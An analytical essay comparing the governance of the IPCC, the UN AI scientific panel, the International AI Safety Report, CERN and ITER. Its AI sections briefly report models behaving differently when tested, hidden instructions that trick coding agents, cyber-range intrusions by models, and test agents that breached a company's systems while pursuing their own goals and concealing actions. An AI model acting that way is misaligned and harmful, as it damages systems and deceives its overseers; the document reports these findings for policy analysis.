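Supporters regard the IPCC as extremely influential. *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, credits the IPCC with giving governments a shared set of facts for negotiations and national commitments. This is plausible, but a report's effect is difficult to separate from everything else that influenced governments at the time.

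The IPCC finished its first assessment in August 1990. That December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention, which governments adopted in May 1992. The negotiators had the report available, and it probably made the negotiations easier to start and gave them a common scientific basis. But governments might well have negotiated a convention without it, since the General Assembly had already raised the possibility of one in 1988, before the IPCC had written anything.

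The evidence is stronger for the special report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments had requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement. It appeared in October 2018 and showed that pathways limiting warming to about 1.5°C reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050, meaning that removals from the atmosphere balance any remaining emissions. Within days the British government cited the report when it asked its official climate advisers whether to tighten the country's 2050 target. They recommended net zero in May 2019, and Parliament made it law in June. Many other countries later chose the same date.

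Even here the report was not the only cause, since Sweden had already adopted a 2045 net zero target in 2017. Governments approved the report's summary by consensus, but two months later, at the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2024 than in 2018, so the report's effect on targets is much clearer than its effect on emissions.

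The IPCC's most direct legal influence comes from its manuals for calculating a country's greenhouse gas emissions. The rules under the Paris Agreement require states to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines in their national inventories. As with the Codex standard for sardines, the legal force comes from another agreement, because the body that wrote the manuals could not make them binding.

### The glacier error and the reforms

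The IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change included a serious error. The chapter on Asia gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly. The date came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors did not correct it. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, after news media around the world had reported it.

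The error was in the full report, not in the summary, where governments and authors had examined every line. It therefore shows a weakness in the review of long chapters rather than in line-by-line approval. Review editors are supposed to catch such cases, but they had too many comments to follow and too little authority to insist on replies.

The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall but its management had not kept up with the growing size of the task. The committee recommended a stronger role for review editors, clearer rules on sources that had not been peer-reviewed, a policy on conflicts of interest, and an executive committee that could act between annual meetings. It also criticised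 IPCC authors for expressing high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them.

The Panel accepted most of this advice over the next two years. It created the executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a formal procedure for correcting errors, and issued new guidance on uncertainty. In November 2011 it finished revising its rules for reviewing reports and approving summaries (IPCC, 2011). But it did not put outsiders on the executive committee, although the reviewers had wanted it to, so the organisation still largely supervises itself. Olivier Leclerc, who has studied the procedures, considers them pivotal in strengthening the Panel's legitimacy when critics challenge it. Because the procedures were written down, the IPCC had specific rules to fix in 2010, and critics could check whether it had fixed them.

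### The dispute over the seventh cycle

The reforms did little about another weakness, which is that governments must agree on when the reports will appear. By late 2026, governments had failed to agree on this at six consecutive sessions over almost three years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) records that one of these sessions, in Hangzhou in February 2025, ran more than 30 hours past its scheduled end.

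The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress held every five years under the Paris Agreement. The second is due to end at a climate summit in late 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three main reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya wanted more time.

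Delegates at the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa narrowed the options to four, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
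| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The options hardly differ on the physical science. The main disagreement is over the reports on damage and on reducing emissions, which have the most direct consequences for policy. Under every option, these two reports would come too late for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028, but under Options 1 and 4 they would still be ready before the final political negotiations.

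India argued that a compressed schedule would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to contribute. Saudi Arabia cited overlapping reviews and governments' limited capacity, and objected to letting the political priorities of a few countries determine the timetable. The concern about capacity is reasonable, because a small ministry may have to comment on several very long drafts at once. But it explains the deadlock less well, because the least developed countries, which have the smallest ministries, supported the faster schedule. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session quotes an envoy from a Pacific island state who called the delay a "travesty".

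Governments then disagreed about the budget too, because some objected to spending plans that appeared to favour a particular timetable. Without an approved budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had. In November, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported that scientists working on the reports had published an open letter about the funding and the schedule.

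Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African governments had warned beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to do so. The IPCC announced in a press release that work on all planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called this "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

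The Panel has continued to seek consensus on the timetable, though it could try to treat it as a procedural matter and vote on it. A vote would end the deadlock but risk alienating governments that must later approve the summaries. In December the delegates postponed the decision to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had warned that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026, so at least one will probably come too late for the stocktake.

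## The UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

Governments can delay an IPCC report for years because they control its wording and its timetable. They have much less control over the two international assessments of AI. One comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report in July 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. The other is the International AI Safety Report, which began as a British initiative in 2023 and has the backing of about 30 governments. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Governments do not formally agree to either assessment, as they do to an IPCC summary, so they can disown it more easily.

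### What the General Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), passed without a vote on 26 August 2025, sets out the panel's mandate. Its forty experts must assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must give the UN one report a year that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it, and they can add thematic briefs on subjects they choose. Military AI is outside their remit. The resolution gives them no power to demand information from companies, and it doesn't oblige any state to act on their findings.

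The members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for a government or an employer. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. The United States, China and Germany each have two nationals on the panel. In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

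The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its report there to governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. The Dialogue has no power to regulate. Its co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the second meeting, in 2027, must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance.

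### The vote on the members

The consensus of August 2025 ended on 12 February 2026, when the list of members came before the Assembly and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

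The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory powers, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about what governments might later do with its findings. The objection still matters because the United States, which voted against the panel, is home to most of the companies whose models the panel has to assess.

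Other governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour, but urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### Where the panel departs from the IPCC

Unlike the IPCC, the AI panel has no plenary of governments to set the outline of a report and approve its summary. Its secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the UN.

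Governments disagreed during the negotiations about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he recalls that these countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any such channel. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that didn't settle how the panel would get its rules of procedure.

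The panel's members are free to write what they want, but governments can still affect its budget, its future membership and whether it continues. The Assembly will appoint the next members when the current terms end in February 2029. Before that, it can reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first called for the panel. The resolution provides staff support only "within existing resources" and otherwise relies on voluntary contributions, so donors also have some influence. The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states.

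The resolution fixed some of these points only weakly, including who would provide the secretariat. Oweke writes that member states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to do so and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. But the head of that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and met in person in Madrid in April. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report*, which organises the findings into seven domains.

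| Domain | An example of the findings |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | The length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months, according to one study |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | In a trial with nearly 1,000 school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved practice results by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse in a later test |
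| Economic implications | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish studies found almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | Attackers who hid instructions in documentation or code tricked AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Additional training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuade people as well as true ones |
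| Culture, autonomy and child safety | People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers optimise models for only a small fraction of them |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but evidence that they work is thin |

The main conclusion is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or control them. Models may recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, and there is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. The panel calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence before they make important decisions, but it may arrive too late to be useful. A second theme is that computing power is concentrated, which leaves most countries dependent on systems they can't build or inspect. The United States has about 75% of the computing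 power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%.

The panel also lists questions it could not answer confidently, such as whether AI's benefits for particular tasks will add up to faster growth of the whole economy, and how much AI increases the risk that a private group could cause a pandemic.

The report handles disagreement less well. It represents "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University object that this hides the disputes that a panel with such a mandate should bring into the open. They want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, present minority positions and adopt calibrated language for uncertainty, as the IPCC does.

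The criticism is only partly fair, because the report does present conflicting research. It includes both the American and the Danish employment figures, and economic forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. But a reader can't tell whether the 40 members themselves were divided on, say, the likelihood of losing control of AI agents, or how confident they were in each finding.

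The absence of government approval probably also affected the report's tone. Like the IPCC, the AI panel must avoid prescribing policy, yet its report says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the most urgent shift is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. Both statements may be right, but delegates in an IPCC approval session would almost certainly have challenged them.

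### What the Geneva Dialogue could do with it

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the report appeared. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society took part (UN News, 2026). Delegates, particularly those from small ministries, had very little time to study the evidence. The summary was available in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. This was a poor start for a body meant to put all governments on an equal footing.

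The Dialogue's task was to hear and discuss the panel's presentation of the report, which it had no power to approve, reject or amend. The formal result is a summary by the co-chairs, who came from El Salvador and Estonia. It records the discussion but commits no government to the findings. Governments will not have to negotiate over such matters until 2027, when the second Dialogue's co-chairs seek "common understandings". The panel's influence will be easier to judge then, by whether its findings appear in a text that states have agreed on.

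### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, the older of the two assessments, began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Governments there supported a review of research on the most advanced models, and Yoshua Bengio became its chair. The report covers only general-purpose AI, mainly its risks and how to manage them. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

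The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), was ready for the next summit, in Seoul, six months later. It had 75 contributors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. These advisers could comment on drafts, but the independent experts, led by Bengio, had "full discretion" over the content. The Irish adviser put a dissent on record, saying that the wording might make humanity's prospects seem bleak whatever anyone did.

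| Edition | Date | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Summit in Seoul |
| First full report | January 2025 | Summit in Paris |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Summit in New Delhi |

Bengio's team introduced the Key Updates because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. For example, writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio could add a note about o3 at the front before publication, whereas the IPCC's procedure would have required governments to agree on the wording.

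The drawback of this freedom is that nominating an adviser to the AI Safety Report does not commit a government to its findings, as approving an IPCC summary does, and the government can later withdraw its support. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the United States had supported the first full edition but declined to back the second. Its withdrawal did not delay publication or change the text, whereas in an approval session American delegates could have blocked sentences about American companies.

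The report's authority therefore rests on its authors' reputation and on how many people choose to use it. Researchers who met in Singapore in 2025 based a shared list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus, on the first full edition. This is evidence of some influence on scientists, but they were the easier audience to persuade.

### One assessment or two

The two assessments overlap, but there is a case for keeping both. Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued for a two-track approach in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2024, a year before the UN panel existed. The UN would run a broad process that involved all member states and covered the full range of AI's effects, while a separate group of independent scientists would report every year on the risks of advanced AI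 alone.

The Carnegie paper's main reason for proposing two tracks was that legitimacy and speed require different procedures. A report meant for every government has to cover subjects that matter to poorer countries, such as languages and access to computing, and involve experts from many regions. This takes time and invites political bargaining. Independent scientists can publish a narrow report sooner and include uncomfortable findings, but many governments will feel that it does not belong to them. The paper warned that one institution trying to do both might do neither well. It also called for the two tracks to coordinate, so that the UN process could draw on the specialised report.

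The UN panel has been faster and freer from governments than the Carnegie paper expected a UN process to be, which weakens the case for a second report. The two reports also overlap. Bengio leads both, and the panel's preliminary report repeatedly cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, including for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Agreement between the two reports on such points is therefore not independent confirmation.

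There is still a good practical argument for keeping both the UN panel and the safety report, because a government that wanted to stop the international assessment of AI would have to stop each one separately. The General Assembly could change or end the panel's mandate in its review of the Global Digital Compact, but the safety report depends instead on Britain and its other backers, which have no control over the panel.

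### Cyber tests and the problem of speed

Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute show how quickly an assessment can become outdated. The institute builds simulated company networks and checks whether an AI model can break into them without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, though the network had no deliberately planted weakness. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

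The December result is limited because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Even so, in about eight months the best result had gone from a first success on an easy network to consistent success on the hardest one.

The panel's publications fit around these dates as follows.

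| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | First success on the institute's small network |
| 1 July 2026 | The panel's preliminary report, with cyber evidence from April and May |
| 21 September 2026 | The panel's first thematic brief, on an incident during the summer |
| 1 December 2026 | The institute reports success on its hardest network |
| May 2027 | The panel's next annual report is due at the second Dialogue |

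A government that relied only on the annual reports would have no information more recent than April until May 2027. Some of that information was already out of date when it was published. The preliminary report describes developers as restricting their strongest cyber models to selected organisations, but on 9 June Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Any annual report would have this problem to some extent. The panel promised to update its findings during the year, and its mandate allows it to issue a brief at any time.

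The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used that power in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel concluded that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It mainly blamed neglected cybersecurity practices, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

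The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" to get it out within a few months of the incident, in time for the world leaders' week at the General Assembly. Council on Foreign Relations fellow Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Speed and scrutiny conflict more for some subjects than for others. Evidence about jobs or languages changes slowly enough for a carefully reviewed yearly report, but cyber abilities change faster and probably need short updates after each major test result, with the annual report explaining what the updates mean together.

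The panel could not have run the network tests itself, because its mandate covers only existing research. It depends on bodies such as the British institute to produce results and be willing to publish them. The preliminary report mentions tests of this general type as a promising way to measure AI agents, but its detailed account of cyber abilities draws on other sources.

### Evidence that companies hold

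Much of that account comes from the companies. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, traced the report's claims about Mythos to three documents: two from Anthropic and one from Mozilla, which had taken part in Anthropic's programme to give the model to defenders. The post calls this a closed circle of interested parties. That criticism is fair, because the panel presented claims by the model's developer and one of its partners as findings, without telling readers how far anyone else had checked them. The post also complains that the record stops at 7 April, which is slightly exaggerated, since the Mozilla document is from May and covers bug fixes for the whole of April.

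Tucker and colleagues make the same point more generally. The panel warns that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. But it relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, and doesn't explain how it corrects for this.

The panel's charts of overall progress use figures from Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations that evaluate models from outside the companies. These figures are better evidence than a developer's announcement, although outside evaluators often need a company's permission to examine a model closely. The panel was right to include the Mythos results, which were the most important cyber development of the spring. But it could have labelled each claim with who had produced and checked it, which would have taken little time.

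### Ties to companies and donors

The experts who understand frontier AI best often work for the companies that build it or receive money from people who invested in those companies. Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies two of them as Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft.

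On 25 September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. A financial tie does not show that anyone changed a finding, and the panel's severe judgement of the OpenAI incident, published four days earlier, does not seem to favour the company. But a donor's interests can also affect which subjects a panel considers urgent, and that influence is much harder to detect in a finished report.

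The UN panel's rules on conflicts of interest are weak. A General Assembly resolution requires nominees to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep disclosing them throughout their terms. The UN cites this requirement as a safeguard of the panel's impartiality. However, the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations, and it doesn't specify when a member must withdraw from a discussion. The preliminary report names the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions.

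Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. They compare several ways to manage conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them. For the AI panel, they recommend public declarations, a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside, and pooled funding that no donor can earmark for a particular report.

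Excluding everyone with industry ties would be simpler, but the panel would lose people who know how frontier models work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a compromise while governments were negotiating the resolution. Companies and civil society groups would each have their own advisory council, and each working group could include at most three experts with industry ties. The final resolution contains neither the councils nor the limit, and only allows the panel to consult outside experts informally.

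### The definition of AI

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the panel's choice of words, comparing its definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped that phrase in 2023. The EU's AI Act still describes a system as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience.

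Salvaggio argues that this definition leaves out the developers, and that laws based on it may overlook them too. For example, if a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, a regulator who sees the system as an independent actor may ask what the chatbot did before asking who trained it to keep users engaged. Salvaggio links the wording to Bengio's concern about AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect, and thinks this picture of powerful machines suits the industry.

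The rest of the report answers much of this criticism. It states that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions", a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval, and it notes that private companies decide on training data, safeguards and release. The panel did not start the trend, since the OECD had removed human-defined objectives from its definition three years earlier. The panel's definition has no legal force, unlike the one in the AI Act, which determines who has to obey that law. But governments often copy definitions from international reports, and the next edition could mention the people who design and deploy AI systems without making the definition less accurate.

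## CERN and ITER: how states steer a shared scientific project

States that direct a joint scientific project decide what research to do next, whereas the IPCC and the two AI assessments review existing research. The two best-known joint projects are CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Each has a founding treaty and a council of member governments. CERN has built a series of large working machines, while ITER is more than a decade behind schedule.

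### What the CERN Convention gives to the Council

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in September 1954, limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. It bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A member therefore does not have to worry that its money will pay for a neighbour's weapons or that the host country will keep the discoveries to itself. The duty to publish covers only CERN's own results, so governments can still withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

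The Council sets CERN's policy, approves its programmes and adopts its budget. Each member state sends up to two delegates and has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, but a new programme needs two-thirds of all members. If CERN had 24 members, 16 would have to vote in favour even if only 18 attended. The Council must define a programme's financial and administrative terms when it approves the programme, and it needs the same majority to change them later.

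CERN's Council decides which collider to build and how much to spend. A Scientific Policy Committee of physicists advises it on what is worth building. Under CERN's *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention*, a Finance Committee examines the budget before the Council votes on it. The Council appoints the Director-General by a vote of two-thirds of all members. The Director-General runs the laboratory and attends the Council without a vote. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

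Every three years the Council sets the members' contributions according to their average net national income over the latest three years with available figures:

State's share of a programme = its income ÷ combined income of all states in the programme

A state with a tenth of the combined income therefore pays a tenth of the cost. The Council can cap the largest share and reduce the contribution of a state with a low income per person. States that join later help pay for what the others have already built.

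Germany pays the most but has one vote, the same as the smallest member. The Convention protects large contributors in other ways. A state must take part in at least one of CERN's basic programmes, but it can stay out of others and pays only for those it has joined. The Council can also set a minimum period of participation in a programme together with a spending limit, which it cannot then raise if any participating state votes against the change.

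### Choosing the next collider

The Council plans for the long term mainly through the European Strategy for Particle Physics, which it updates every few years on the advice of physicists. In the latest update, it had to decide what should follow the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. The LHC is due to stop operating in 2041.

| Date | Step |
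|---|---|
| 2020 | The previous update gives priority to a collider for studying the Higgs boson in detail |
| March 2024 | The Council starts the new update |
| March 2025 | CERN and its partners publish a feasibility study of the Future Circular Collider (FCC) |
| June 2025 | Hundreds of physicists debate the competing proposals at an open meeting in Venice |
| November 2025 | The Council reviews the feasibility study |
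| December 2025 | The European Strategy Group drafts its recommendations in Ascona, Switzerland |
| 22 May 2026 | The Council adopts the update in Budapest |
| June 2026 | The Council approves the management's plans for a detailed reference design |
| 2028 | The Council is due to decide whether to build the machine |

Physicists sent in more than 260 written submissions (CERN, 2026). The Council had asked the group for a preferred option, and for ranked alternatives in case it proved infeasible or uncompetitive (CERN, 2025). The group chose the FCC-ee, a version of the FCC that would collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles. These collisions produce less debris than the LHC's proton collisions, so physicists can measure the results more precisely. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) describes a 90.7-kilometre ring that would produce about 2.7 million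 Higgs bosons over 15 years. The tunnel could later house a more powerful proton collider.

The Council's vote in May was unanimous, but it did not commit any government to paying. The machine would cost about €16 billion, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026), or roughly what CERN normally spends in a decade. In *Regrouping for success* (2026), the Council's president, Costas Fountas, lists two sources of extra money so far: €860 million pledged by private donors and €3 billion in the European Commission's draft of the next long-term EU budget. Together these would cover about a quarter of the cost. The €3 billion is uncertain because governments still have to agree on the EU budget, and their talks failed on 27 November, according to Euronews' *EU budget summit collapses as row over money exposes strategy clash* (2026).

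Germany is the most important doubter. It had said before the vote that it would not raise its contribution, according to Scientific American's *Who Will Build the Next Giant Particle Collider?*. The article also warned that a similar Chinese machine might weaken the case for the FCC. CERN's Director-General, Mark Thomson, answers that member states and their companies would benefit from new technology such as high-temperature superconductors. He also points out that governments founded CERN when Europe was still recovering from the Second World War.

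Another objection is that CERN has no cheaper alternative. Physics World's *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky*, an opinion article, argues that CERN needs a "Plan B" and that other machines would cost a few billion euros at most. The strategy's official fallback is a reduced FCC-ee, which would presumably still need most of the long tunnel. Some governments have asked for more information for their own approval procedures, and CERN's management has promised them a comparison of options on paper. But the Council did not support developing other designs in parallel, so CERN will have no other machine ready to build if the money cannot be found by 2028.

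Fountas writes that the strategic question "is now answered", which is true of the scientific part, since physicists compared the options in public and most agreed on one. Governments still have to make the harder decision. Two-thirds of the members could approve the FCC-ee as a new programme against Germany's wishes, but the others would then have to replace any money Germany refused to provide. The results of public consultations in France and Switzerland, which would host the tunnel, will also affect the decision.

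### ITER: members deliver parts instead of money

ITER's seven members are China, the EU (through its nuclear energy community, Euratom), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) reproduces the treaty they signed. The project aims to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can be a practical source of energy for peaceful purposes.

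The members also have a council, but its voting rules give each of them much more power to block a decision than CERN's do.

| Decision | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| A new programme at CERN, or ITER's total budget | Two-thirds of all members | Unanimity |
| How members share the costs | Two-thirds of all members | Unanimity |
| Appointing the Director-General | Two-thirds of all members | Unanimity |
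| Annual budget | Two-thirds of the members voting | Consensus if possible, otherwise votes weighted by contribution |
| Admitting a new member | Unanimity | Unanimity |

CERN and ITER differ most in how their members contribute. CERN's members mainly send money, and CERN buys most of its accelerator equipment itself. ITER's members contribute mostly in kind, by supplying finished components and some staff, and give a smaller amount of cash. Each member has a "domestic agency" that places the contracts, usually with the member's own industry. The EU covers about 45% of construction, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

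For example, Europe agreed to make five of the nine sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel, and South Korea agreed to make the other four. Europe's agency worked with Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto on the last European sector. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported in October that this sector was complete. All nine sectors have to fit together very precisely, although they come from factories on two continents.

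Governments accepted this arrangement because it lets their companies learn to build fusion equipment. The treaty also gives every member equal access to the results. A member that makes an invention while working on ITER can keep the rights to it, but must license it free of charge to the others for publicly funded fusion research. ITER must publish its scientific findings, but may first give inventors a reasonable time to apply for patents. Members can use what they gain from the project only for peaceful purposes, whereas the CERN Convention bars only CERN itself from military work. ITER's members can use technology they developed independently as they wish, and the treaty does not override their export controls.

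### The delays and the bill

The EU's cost estimates are the easiest to follow because auditors publish them.

| Plan | First operation | Fusion with deuterium and tritium | Estimated European cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | €6.6 billion for construction, in 2008 prices |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €12 billion for construction, in 2008 prices |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €25.8 billion for all obligations, in 2024 prices |

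Deuterium and tritium are the forms of hydrogen that would fuel a power plant, so ITER cannot achieve its main goal before the phase that uses them. Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors’ concerns* (2018) reported an 82% rise in construction costs since 2010. The latest figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because it covers more than construction and uses newer prices. The European Court of Auditors found a like-for-like rise of 19%, from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion, and identified the 2024 plan as the main reason. There is no precise total for all seven members because each pays its own suppliers in its own currency.

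Some of the causes were technical or outside anyone's control. In a presentation on the new plan, Alain Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, listed late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the nuclear regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. Nuclear Engineering International explains that to start in 2025, ITER would have had to run a machine with known defects. Its managers dropped that date and planned a more complete machine that could begin useful research sooner after start-up.

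### What reviewers blame

The treaty requires an independent assessor to examine ITER's management every two years. The 2013 assessment, led by the American laboratory manager William Madia, criticised slow decisions and unclear responsibilities between the central organisation and the domestic agencies. ITER's Director-General has to ensure that every component is fit for use, but the agencies control most of the contracts and money. If a supplier is late or a part does not fit, the Director-General usually has to persuade an agency to act. In 2015 a new Director-General, Bernard Bigot, gained more authority, a reserve fund and a joint board with the heads of the agencies.

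Contributions in kind also make design changes harder, because a change can reopen the question of who supplies what. When ITER replaced beryllium with tungsten on the wall facing the hot fuel, the reactor needed 48 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the fuel with microwaves. Europe's agency proposed to supply up to 16 of them in return for paying less cash. CERN's management could simply have bought them, provided the budget allowed it.

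Auditors have also criticised Europe's agency. In 2014 they found that it still had no contractual system to limit and penalise overruns by suppliers (Research Professional News, *Auditors warn of Iter cost increase*). A later audit found weaknesses in procurement, staffing and project management (Agence Europe, *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*). These were partly management failures, and a better agency could have avoided some of them under the same treaty.

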